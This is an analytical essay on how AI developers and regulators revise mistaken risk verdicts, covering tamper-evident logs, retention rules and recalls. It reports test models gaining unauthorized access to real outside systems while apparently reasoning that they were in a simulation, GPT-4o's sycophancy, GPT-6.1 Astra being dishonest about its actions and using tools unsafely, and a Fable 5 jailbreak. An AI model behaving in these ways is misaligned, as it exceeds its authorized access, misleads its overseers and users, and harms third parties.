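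Anthropic's judgment also determines when it must get an outside review. The policy requires one if a report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research and the redactions prevent readers from assessing the report's conclusions. The August dispute over whether the speed-up was 1.97 or 2 therefore mattered more than the small difference suggests. The rule didn't apply to the July models because Anthropic had concluded that they were below the threshold, though METR reviewed two sections anyway. Anthropic has since announced that it meets the threshold, so the next heavily redacted report will probably need a full outside review.

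### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, puts similar duties into law. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must review their published safety frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

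The law also requires each framework to describe how the company will revisit it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". So the company sets its own criteria and decides whether they have been met. It also decides when it has modified a model "substantially" enough to need a new public report on its risks. The state learns somewhat more than the public, because the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

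California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The law doesn't expressly require a company to correct such a statement after discovering that it was wrong, but repeating it after that would be much harder to defend.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk describes duties much like California's: large developers must review and update their frameworks every year, and republish them with a justification after "material" changes. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which describes the amendment before its final passage, gives a 30-day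 deadline for republishing.

As in California, the developer makes the first decision about what is material. But New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules for these companies. That office might eventually define more precisely the words that each company now interprets for itself.

Both laws focus on changes to the framework, but one of a company's risk verdicts can go badly out of date while its framework stays the same. The EU's Code handles this better because its triggers apply to the reasons for accepting a particular model's risks.

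### The search Anthropic began after OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21, 2026 led Anthropic to reopen its own past evaluations. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations in total. The tests should have had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with an outside company that built them left it open.

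The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The two affected organizations it could initially reach hadn't noticed either. Once Anthropic started looking, it found all three incidents by the next day.

Routine spot checks would probably not have done as well. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 had only about a 4% chance of including any. Finding them required searching the whole collection for a particular kind of failure, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have thought of doing so before July. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote in a letter to the company that nothing in its account suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. This seems right about the systems in place that spring, although Anthropic has since added more monitoring.

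According to Casar's letter, an internal OpenAI team had seen unauthorized communication by the models in late May, but nobody passed on how serious it was. About eight weeks passed before the public disclosure. A company therefore needs to decide in advance who should hear about a warning and who has the authority to act on it.

Anthropic's search was also incomplete. It had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and they missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found those tests in August while preparing files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

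Closer study of the known incidents also changed Anthropic's explanation of them. In July, the company described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made such strong claims in July. Publishing quickly was still the better choice because it let other developers start checking their own tests a month earlier.

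The January incident is also relevant to Anthropic's February verdict that the risk from misalignment was "very low". It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report, and Anthropic didn't know about the incident when it published the report. So the evidence for that verdict had a gap, much like the evidence for the verdict on biological weapons. The incident may not show that "very low" was wrong, because it happened in a hacking test without the usual safeguards and Anthropic has examined it only briefly. But it is a good reason to reopen the February verdict itself, instead of relying on the higher rating for later models.

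METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. That is much more access than Jurkovic and colleagues had when they reviewed the August report, so METR can look for incidents that Anthropic's searches missed.

### Old drugs and old reactors

Regulators in other industries have reopened approvals on a much larger scale. In 1962 the US Congress required drug makers to show that their products worked, whereas a 1938 law had required them to show only that the products were safe. The new requirement also covered drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 1938 and 1962. This was a redefinition, since the old approvals could still be correct about safety. Nobody knew how many of the drugs would meet the new standard.

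In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to find out whether drugs already on the market worked. In the Drug Efficacy Study, 30 panels of experts reviewed more than 3,000 products and about 16,000 claims about what they could treat. The FDA then had to act on the panels' findings. By 1984 it had ruled on all but 167 of 3,443 products, finding 2,225 effective and 1,051 (nearly a third of those decided) not effective.

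The panels finished their work in about three years, but the FDA was still acting on it 15 years later. Some manufacturers fought the decisions in court, and drugs with doubtful evidence often stayed on sale during further studies and hearings. After the American Public Health Association sued, a federal court ordered the FDA in 1972 to move faster. Much of the benefit of reopening a judgment therefore depends on whether the old one stays in force while people argue about the new one.

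Nuclear regulators in many countries review plant safety on a schedule. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a thorough review of each plant about every ten years, and EU law has required one at least that often since 2014. The agency's guidance divides the review into 14 topics, including aging equipment, natural hazards and lessons from other plants. Reviewers compare the plant with current standards as well as those from when it was built, so it can need upgrades even if nothing in it has deteriorated.

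These reviews usually lead to improvements rather than closure. France's fourth round covered 32 of its oldest reactors, which were reaching 40 years old. In February 2021 the nuclear regulator set the general conditions for running them for another ten years. The operator, EDF, had to make several changes, including some to reduce the risk of a molten core breaking through the base of the building. Each reactor also needs its own review. The first, Tricastin 1, had its ten-year inspection in 2019 and received permission to continue in 2023.

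After a major accident, regulators reassess safety before the next scheduled review. Following the Fukushima disaster in 2011, European countries carried out special "stress tests" of their nuclear plants outside the ten-year review cycle. AI companies could also combine scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by other operators' accidents, and the EU's Code already includes both.

AI reviews couldn't copy the ten-year interval. Steel and concrete age slowly and in ways that engineers mostly understand, whereas AI time horizons would double almost 28 times in ten years at METR's older rate. By then the models under review would be long obsolete, and outsiders might have no way to run them.

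The drug review also had easier questions to answer. A drug from 1950 was still the same compound in 1966, and a trial with a few hundred patients can often show whether a drug works, but no trial of that size can show that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. A similar review of old AI safety verdicts would probably leave a much larger share undecided than the drug review did, which still had 167 products pending in 1984.

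The FDA and the French regulator could also refuse to let a product or plant continue. Under the AI rules described above, the developer usually decides first whether there is anything to review, and the public may not find out if it decides wrongly.

But AI companies can re-examine old evidence much faster than anyone could in 1966. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in about a day, though it missed one incident, and finished searching 481 million transcripts within weeks. A company that keeps its transcripts could search them again whenever a competitor reports a new kind of failure.

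## Keeping the original record while changing the verdict

In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in a new report that the risk from known biological weapons in February had been low rather than very low. It left the rating in the February report unchanged, although correcting it there might seem more honest, since otherwise a known error stays in print. Auditors want records that nobody can alter, but they also want judgments that people can correct, which sounds like a contradiction.

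Anthropic can change its verdict and keep the original record because the record only describes what the company concluded at the time. Anthropic concluded in February that the risk was very low, and the record of that remains accurate even though Anthropic no longer accepts the conclusion. The current verdict can change whenever the evidence does. Readers who find the old record also need a notice that directs them to the current verdict.

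Bookkeepers have long corrected mistakes without erasing them. A bookkeeper who enters $500 instead of $50 keeps that entry and adds another that subtracts $450 and refers to the first. The balance is then right and the mistake is still visible. In an *append-only record*, the same rule covers every entry, so people can add new ones but can't alter or remove old ones unnoticed.

### Silent edits and unmarked originals

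If Anthropic had edited the February rating without telling anyone, people who had quoted the original would appear to have misquoted it. A customer who chose Claude Opus 4.6 partly because of the rating would have trouble showing what the company had told them. Researchers could no longer count how often a developer's ratings turn out too low, which is one of the few ways to judge how far to trust the next one. A reviewer checking whether the February verdict was reasonable would have to ask the people who wrote it, whose memories have probably shifted toward what they learned later.

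Leaving the old report up without a notice misleads a different group, the people who reach it through a search engine or an old link. The February report lists biological filters among the model's safeguards, and these readers would have no reason to suspect that the filters had a gap.

Readers can also miss small corrections. Anthropic lowered three of Opus 4.6's test scores between February 17 and March 6, but an earlier copy of the system card has its own web address, and its list of changes ends on February 10. Anyone who saved that link sees the old scores and no sign that newer ones exist.

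### Two dates for every judgment

A good record gives two dates for each judgment: the date or period it describes and the day somebody entered it. Database designers call these "valid time" and "transaction time". They can be far apart. The August risk report came out on August 14, as Constantin noted, but covered the period to July 15. Some of the judgments from 2026 would look like this:

| Subject | Date described | Date entered | Judgment |
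|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from known chemical and biological weapons | February | February | Very low but not negligible (Anthropic) |
| Risk from known chemical and biological weapons | February | August 14 | Low (Anthropic) |
| Threshold for automated research | July 15 | August 14 | Not met (Anthropic) |
| Threshold for automated research | July 15 | November 5 | Plausibly met (METR) |
| Threshold for automated research | November 10 | November 10 | Met (Anthropic) |

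A reader can find what Anthropic believed on June 1 about the biological risk in February by taking the rows that describe February, ignoring any entered after June 1, and reading the most recent entry that remains. The answer is "very low but not negligible". With September 1 as the cutoff, the same steps give "low" for February.

The dates also help distinguish corrections from updates. A company that enters a new verdict about an old date is correcting itself, while a new verdict about a later date is probably an update. Redefinitions need another column for the version of the standard that applied, because readers could otherwise mistake a change in the threshold for a change in the model.

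Developers and evaluators already publish some of these dates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has an assessment window from February 16 to March 16. Anthropic's scaling policy requires a coverage date for each risk report, but a footnote allows reports to include newer information without guaranteeing that it is complete. So a reader can't assume a report mentions everything important that happened in the few weeks before publication.

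Anthropic's (2025) earlier pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models was looser about dates. Anthropic described the state of risk in early summer, relied mostly on evidence up to August 20, and then made further edits after outside and internal reviews. People often write long reports this way, but dating each important claim would show readers which parts came later.

### Change lists and paired reviews

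Anthropic's system cards can include a dated list of changes near the front. The list for Opus 4.6 gives the old and new values of each corrected score, and usually the reason. On February 17, the company lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% because a better detector had found three more cases of cheating.

On March 6 Anthropic lowered two scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. The single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%, and the multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. To correct the single-agent score, Anthropic marked three suspect answers wrong. For the multi-agent score, it blocked the leaked solutions and reran 11 suspect problems, eight of which the model still solved. Anthropic also disclosed that it had rechecked only the best single-agent setup, so the scores for other setups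 may still be slightly too high.

None of these corrections matters much for safety. A more interesting entry concerns the card's commitment to write sabotage reports for "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". On February 10, Anthropic inserted "frontier" before "models", explaining that this matched the original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. The added word narrows a safety promise, so it would have looked suspicious if someone had found it by comparing saved copies. But the list gives both wordings and the reason, so anyone can check the explanation against the older card.

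Small changes can also matter to people who want to repeat a test. Six days after the date on the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one section. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and a model that can use more of them can often do better.

A list of changes doesn't preserve the old document. In its scaling policy, Anthropic promises to keep past versions of its safety roadmap online. For the policy itself, it promises only to keep the current version on its website and to record the differences in a change log. The policy's section on risk reports contains no promise to keep earlier versions available.

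METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the original on February 11, 2026. METR sent back a draft review two weeks later, Anthropic revised the report, and METR received the new version on March 3. METR recommends that readers use its review of the February version, the report "as originally received".

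The March version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix with the full text of every issue METR dropped: two significant, six minor, and one already mostly settled in private correspondence. In one dropped issue, METR had wanted clearer and preferably testable claims about the abilities a model would need for sabotage. The overall verdict was the same in both reviews, but readers can see what outside criticism changed. That was harder with the 2025 pilot, when, according to METR, both Anthropic's report and the review went through several revisions before publication.

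METR used the same method in April for Anthropic's argument about automated research. In its original review, METR raised a significant issue about the blank survey answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no". In the updated review, METR "did not have any issues" with how Anthropic presented the evidence, because it assumed that Anthropic would fix the count. METR was right to recommend the original, because the newer version mentions the mistake only in a footnote and an appendix, where a reader can miss it.

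METR wrote the updated reviews before Anthropic had amended the public reports, though it expected Anthropic to do so. In the April case, it was reviewing changes it only anticipated, and readers can't compare the review with the amended report until that report is published. METR promised a further review if the published changes materially affected its opinions.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

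Everything so far depends on trusting whoever holds the files, since outsiders can't easily confirm that a list of changes is complete. Cryptographers solve this part of the problem well with a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

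To build a *hash chain*, the record keeper computes each new fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes "very low" to "low" in entry 5, h₅ changes, which changes h₆ and every fingerprint after it. Anyone who saved the latest fingerprint before the edit will find that it no longer matches. Haber and Stornetta (1991) described this method in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. Their company, Surety, later published fingerprints in the classified section of the *New York Times*, so secretly rewriting its records would have required altering every library's copy of the newspaper.

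Checking an old entry in a chain can be slow because the checker has to recompute every later link. Checking one in a *Merkle tree* is much faster. To build the tree, the record keeper hashes every entry, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint, the "root", is left. Each round of pairing halves the number of fingerprints, so 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries take 20 rounds.

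Suppose a reviewer has saved the root and wants to check that a certain verdict is in the log. The log supplies 20 hashes, one for the neighboring branch at each level. The reviewer hashes the verdict, combines the result with the first of the 20, combines that result with the next, and so on. If the 20th combination equals the saved root, the log contains the verdict exactly as written. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and a log twice as large would need only one more.

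Merkle trees are useful for the evidence behind a developer's reports. Eighteen hashes would be enough to check any one of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July, and 29 would be enough for any one of the 481 million transcripts it searched later. If Anthropic had logged the transcripts in a Merkle tree at the time, it could show METR one of them and prove that nobody had altered it since, without handing over the rest. A developer that publishes a few dozen reports a year doesn't need a Merkle tree for the reports themselves, since a checker could download them all.

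Web browsers already use such logs. When you visit a website, your browser checks the site's certificate, a file used to verify its identity. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and the public didn't find out for weeks. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) then specified a system of public logs in *Certificate Transparency*. Each log keeps certificates in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the current root. Another short list of hashes is enough to prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries, unaltered. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

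### What a log can't prove

A log like this proves that an entry existed by the time an outsider saved the root, and that nobody has changed it since. It can't prove that the entry was true. If Anthropic had logged its February report, the log would have preserved the false assumption that the filters were running everywhere that mattered. The log also can't prove that the dates inside an entry are correct. If a company wrote in August that it had held some view since May, the log would confirm only that it wrote this in August.

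A log also can't include what nobody recorded. Anthropic's filters logged none of the contractor traffic, so there would have been no filter records to protect. Certificate Transparency discourages omissions because Chrome has, since 2018, rejected new public certificates that come without evidence of logging. Customers and regulators could likewise refuse to rely on any risk verdict that isn't in a log. That would lead companies to log the verdicts they publish, but it wouldn't force them to record worrying internal results.

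A dishonest log keeper could also show different trees to different people, and every proof would still verify. People can catch this only by comparing the roots they received. Anthropic's policy requires it to share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, which is already enough people to make such a trick risky.

Hash functions also become less secure over time. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function that many systems had relied on. Anyone who wants a record to last ten years needs a plan to rehash old entries with a stronger function before the original one is broken.

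### Why a notice isn't enough

Anthropic's blank survey answer also led to an error in METR's March review. The review stated that all five employees who first gave worrying answers changed them after Anthropic followed up. By late April, METR had learned that one of the five never directly answered the question. The March review should stay as METR wrote it, with a notice about the later finding. But many people who relied on it will have saved a copy or read a summary, and may never see the notice.

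Evidence from science suggests that people's failure to acknowledge a changed verdict is a serious problem. When a journal retracts an article, it normally keeps the article available but marks it as retracted. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They found that only 722 of the 13,252 passages citing these papers after retraction, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction.

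That figure may be a little unfair to the citing authors, some of whom had presumably finished writing before the retraction. Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report*, followed citations through 2019 to a falsified trial of omega-3 supplements that a journal retracted in 2008. Of the 112 later citations whose text they could analyze, 107 didn't mention the retraction. Publication delay can't explain those results, but authors may work from saved copies or take a reference from another article without opening the original.

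A company that changes a risk verdict should contact the people who relied on the old one. It can identify some of them from its records of which verdicts depend on which, and others from its lists of customers, regulators and outside reviewers. It should give them both verdicts and the date each one describes, explain whether the new one is a correction or an update, and identify decisions they may need to recheck.

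Even direct messages often fail to get a problem publicly acknowledged. In *A randomized trial alerting authors* (2022), Avenell, Bolland and colleagues emailed the people who had written 88 systematic reviews and clinical guidelines that cited retracted trials. Removing those trials would probably have changed the findings of 45 of the 88. About half of the people emailed replied, but a year later only nine of the publications had a published notice about the problem. Copying in the journal's editor didn't produce more replies.

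The researchers suggested marking the affected publications until their authors resolve the concerns. AI developers could easily do the same, using software to mark every dependent verdict as "under review" on the day of a correction and keep the mark until somebody rechecks it. The warning would then be there even if nobody acted, whereas in the email trial errors stayed unmarked when authors did nothing.

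### Personal data, dangerous details and redactions

Some information shouldn't stay in a permanent record. Transcripts can identify contractors or users, and European law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A test report might also turn out to contain details that would help somebody build a weapon.

The log can hold a fingerprint (a hash) of each document, while the company keeps the text somewhere it can delete or lock it. A plain hash can still expose a short entry such as a person's name, because anyone can hash a list of likely names and look for a match. To prevent this, the company should add a long random number to the text before hashing and store that number with the text. After it deletes both, the fingerprint still shows that an entry existed on the logged date but reveals practically nothing about the contents.

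Once text is deleted, nobody can check what it contained, so a company could delete embarrassing evidence and claim it was personal data. The company should have to log each deletion, the reason for it, and the role of the person who approved it. For dangerous technical details, a sealed copy with a regulator is probably better than deletion.

Redacted reports raise a similar problem because the public has to trust the company about the missing parts. Anthropic's policy requires the company to disclose each redaction, and Anthropic aims to give a brief reason. In the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic withheld text that it thought would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. METR read the five redacted passages and agreed that releasing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without helping the public understand the risk much better.

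METR still found faults in the redaction labels. Anthropic had attributed four redactions to intellectual property, but one of those passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic labeled the fifth redaction "public safety", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could publish some information from one passage with little downside.

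These checks are useful only if the full text stays the same. Anthropic could hash each passage separately, with its own random number, and publish the root hash with the redacted report. Years later, it could release a single passage and prove that the wording was original. This would have helped with the August report, whose private version was less definite than the public one, according to Brinsa. It would also help with METR's heavily redacted November assessment. If Congress ever obtains the full text, it could use a hash from November to check whether anyone had changed it.

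Permanent records may make people less candid. An engineer might not write down a half-formed worry if a court could demand the file in five years. A sensible compromise is to keep final verdicts and their evidence permanently but let people discard rough drafts. Jurkovic and colleagues did something similar in October, when they summarized the minor changes they had made after Anthropic's feedback without publishing every draft.

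### How long developers must keep records

The retention rules in Europe and California cover different parts of the record:

| Rule | What the company must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation, quality-management records and the declaration that the system complies | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs that the system generates automatically and the company controls | As long as its purpose requires, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |
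| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models | Earlier versions of the model's documentation | Until 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | The unredacted information behind any redaction in a published safety document | Five years |

SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing what it protects. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so the state has something to examine if it later suspects a company of hiding a risk. However, the law doesn't expressly require companies to keep superseded safety frameworks online.

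None of these rules expressly requires records that outsiders can check for alterations. The AI Act also requires companies to keep technical documentation up to date, so a company might overwrite an old risk estimate and believe it was complying. The Code is better here because it covers earlier versions.

The six-month minimum applies to systems such as software that screens job applicants, not to transcripts of a developer's own tests, for which it would be much too short. Anthropic did not find the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August, about seven months later, and its contractor platforms went without biological filters for eleven months. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would have had no record of the January incident and could have searched only about half of the period when the filters were off.

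## Withdrawal, repair and recall after a mistaken verdict

When a developer finds that a released system is more dangerous than it thought, it has to reduce the danger as well as correct the record, because a correction doesn't protect people who are still using the system. It also has to help people already harmed, and it usually has to do both before it fully understands the problem.

### From a warning to a recall

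The possible responses range from a warning to a full recall. *Withdrawal* stops further supply of a product, while *recall* takes back or disables what users already have. How much each response achieves depends on who holds the model:

| Response | Model on the developer's own servers | Model whose weights people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | Can reach every account holder | Reaches mainly people who follow the developer's announcements |
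| Added safeguards | Apply to everyone at once | Users can leave them out or remove them |
| Restricted access | Limits use to people the developer has vetted | Affects only new downloads |
| Return to an earlier version | The developer switches everyone back | Each user chooses which version to run |
| Withdrawal | New customers can't start using it | The official download disappears, but copies still circulate |
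| Recall | The developer switches it off | Depends on every holder's cooperation |

The choice depends partly on how severe, likely and reversible the harm is. A flaw that could help somebody kill thousands of people justifies a shutdown on fairly weak evidence. Nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once they are out, so waiting for a full investigation could be a serious mistake. A temporary pause also needs less evidence than a permanent withdrawal, because the developer can end it at any time.

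The developer should compare the faulty system with whatever people would use in its place. Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag urgent scans, and the model turns out to miss 4% of urgent cases instead of the 1% its developer estimated. If the staff would miss 6% without it, switching it off means missing 60 of every thousand urgent cases instead of 40, so the hospital should keep the model for now and add a second check. If the staff would miss only 2%, the hospital should stop using the model.

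Withdrawing a model abruptly can do damage even when a good replacement exists. Customers have to switch in a hurry, perhaps to a system nobody has tested for their purpose. Ordinary users can also depend on a model more than its developer realizes. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 to make way for GPT-5, so many people objected that the company soon restored the older model for paying customers.

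### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

A few months earlier, OpenAI had reversed an update to GPT-4o because the new version was too sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

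In the final part of training, OpenAI rates a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers that rate highly. The update added ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main rating signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

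OpenAI's standard tests of the new version looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. However, such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal that had probably helped cause the problem. A model trained to win approval was likely to get good feedback, so the trial was not much of an independent check.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, and its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The testers' remarks look more important in hindsight, and a company that blocked every model that felt slightly off might release very little. Still, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and hadn't required a test for it before release.

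OpenAI acted quickly once it recognized the problem. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which reduced the problem while engineers prepared a full reversal. On Monday they began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

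The update was easy to withdraw because OpenAI ran every copy of the model, the previous version still worked, and few customers could have built anything around the new one in less than a week.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and give more weight to its hands-on testers' views. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would block releases over problems such as deception even when it couldn't measure them precisely. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so it promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

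There is some evidence that the promise about blocking releases had a practical effect. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model became more deceptive and more likely to fail to ask for authorization. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). No customers had to give up a model they relied on. Google also avoided that problem when it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public at launch (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

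Repair was the weakest part of the GPT-4o response. Returning to the old version protected people in future conversations, but it did nothing for those who had already quit a job or stopped taking medication with the model's encouragement. OpenAI's detailed account describes no effort to find them. The company could easily have sent everyone who had used the faulty version a short message explaining that its advice had been unreliable.

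### The suspension of Fable 5

A suspension in June 2026 was much more disruptive, and it's doubtful that the original verdict was mistaken. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity.

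Three days later, the US government barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what the company considered a narrow flaw.

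The flaw was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the suspension did little to limit what attackers could do.

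Anthropic was defending its own product, and it says the government's letter gave no specific details, so there is little to compare its account with. But outsiders can check its main claim fairly easily by giving the same tasks to the other models. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order, with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and those requests go to the older Opus 4.8.

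A narrower response was probably available from the start. Anthropic could have sent security-related requests to a weaker model while it trained the filter, and left everyone else's work alone. The government may not have known on June 12 how serious the jailbreak was, and a pause of a few days seems defensible when the possible harm is a large cyberattack. A 19-day pause is harder to justify if a comparison with older models could have shown within hours that the technique added little.

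Much of the disruption fell on customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool, sales platform and code-management system that called the two models, and to consider disabling or rerouting it. Security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access to it for at least two weeks. Customers can get through such a stop much more easily if they keep a list of what depends on each model and have tested a substitute.

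Afterwards, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily people can find the technique. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first of these. Developers have an interest in a scale that makes most jailbreaks look minor, so it would be better if governments helped set the scores that lead to a suspension.

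### What the EU can require

The EU's AI Act covers most of these responses, but its most direct duty on developers of high-risk systems doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 20*, a company with "reason to consider" that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". This duty applies even if the company has ignored the evidence. The company must also tell distributors and the organizations using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

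Article 20 doesn't mention the people a faulty system has judged. If hiring software wrongly rejected applicants for six months, the employer would hear about the fault, but the article doesn't require anyone to tell the applicants. Proper repair would mean reconsidering their applications as well as fixing the software.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Article 20 along with most other rules for high-risk systems. Article 20 now applies from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

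The amendments did not change Articles 79, 82 and 93, which have all applied since August 2, 2026. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 79*, a national authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict, ban or recall the system in its own country. Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system violates one of the Act's prohibitions.

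Fifteen working days is three weeks, and starts only after the authority has found a violation. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update about five days after first releasing it. For a hosted model, the developer will usually act much faster than the regulator, and the regulator is mainly useful when a developer refuses to act.

*Article 82*, also in the European Commission's text, comes closest of these rules to addressing an honest mistake. It covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, perhaps because the standards missed a hazard. Even if the system passed every required test, the authority can make the company remove the danger, within a period the authority may set. The Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. The rules that define high-risk systems don't start to apply until December 2027, so Article 82 will probably have little effect before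 then.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, comply with their duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before requesting measures to reduce a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about large-scale harm. Oddly, the clause on recall omits that condition and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Developers that ignore a request can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

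The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build products on these models report a developer they think has breached its duties.

The July amendments also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most AI products whose developer also built the underlying model. ChatGPT would be an example. The Office can order these products off the market and fine companies that ignore its orders, by up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It can also close a case by making a company's promises binding. It can later reopen the case, and so correct a mistaken risk judgment, if the facts change materially or the company gave it incomplete or misleading information.

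### What US law offers instead

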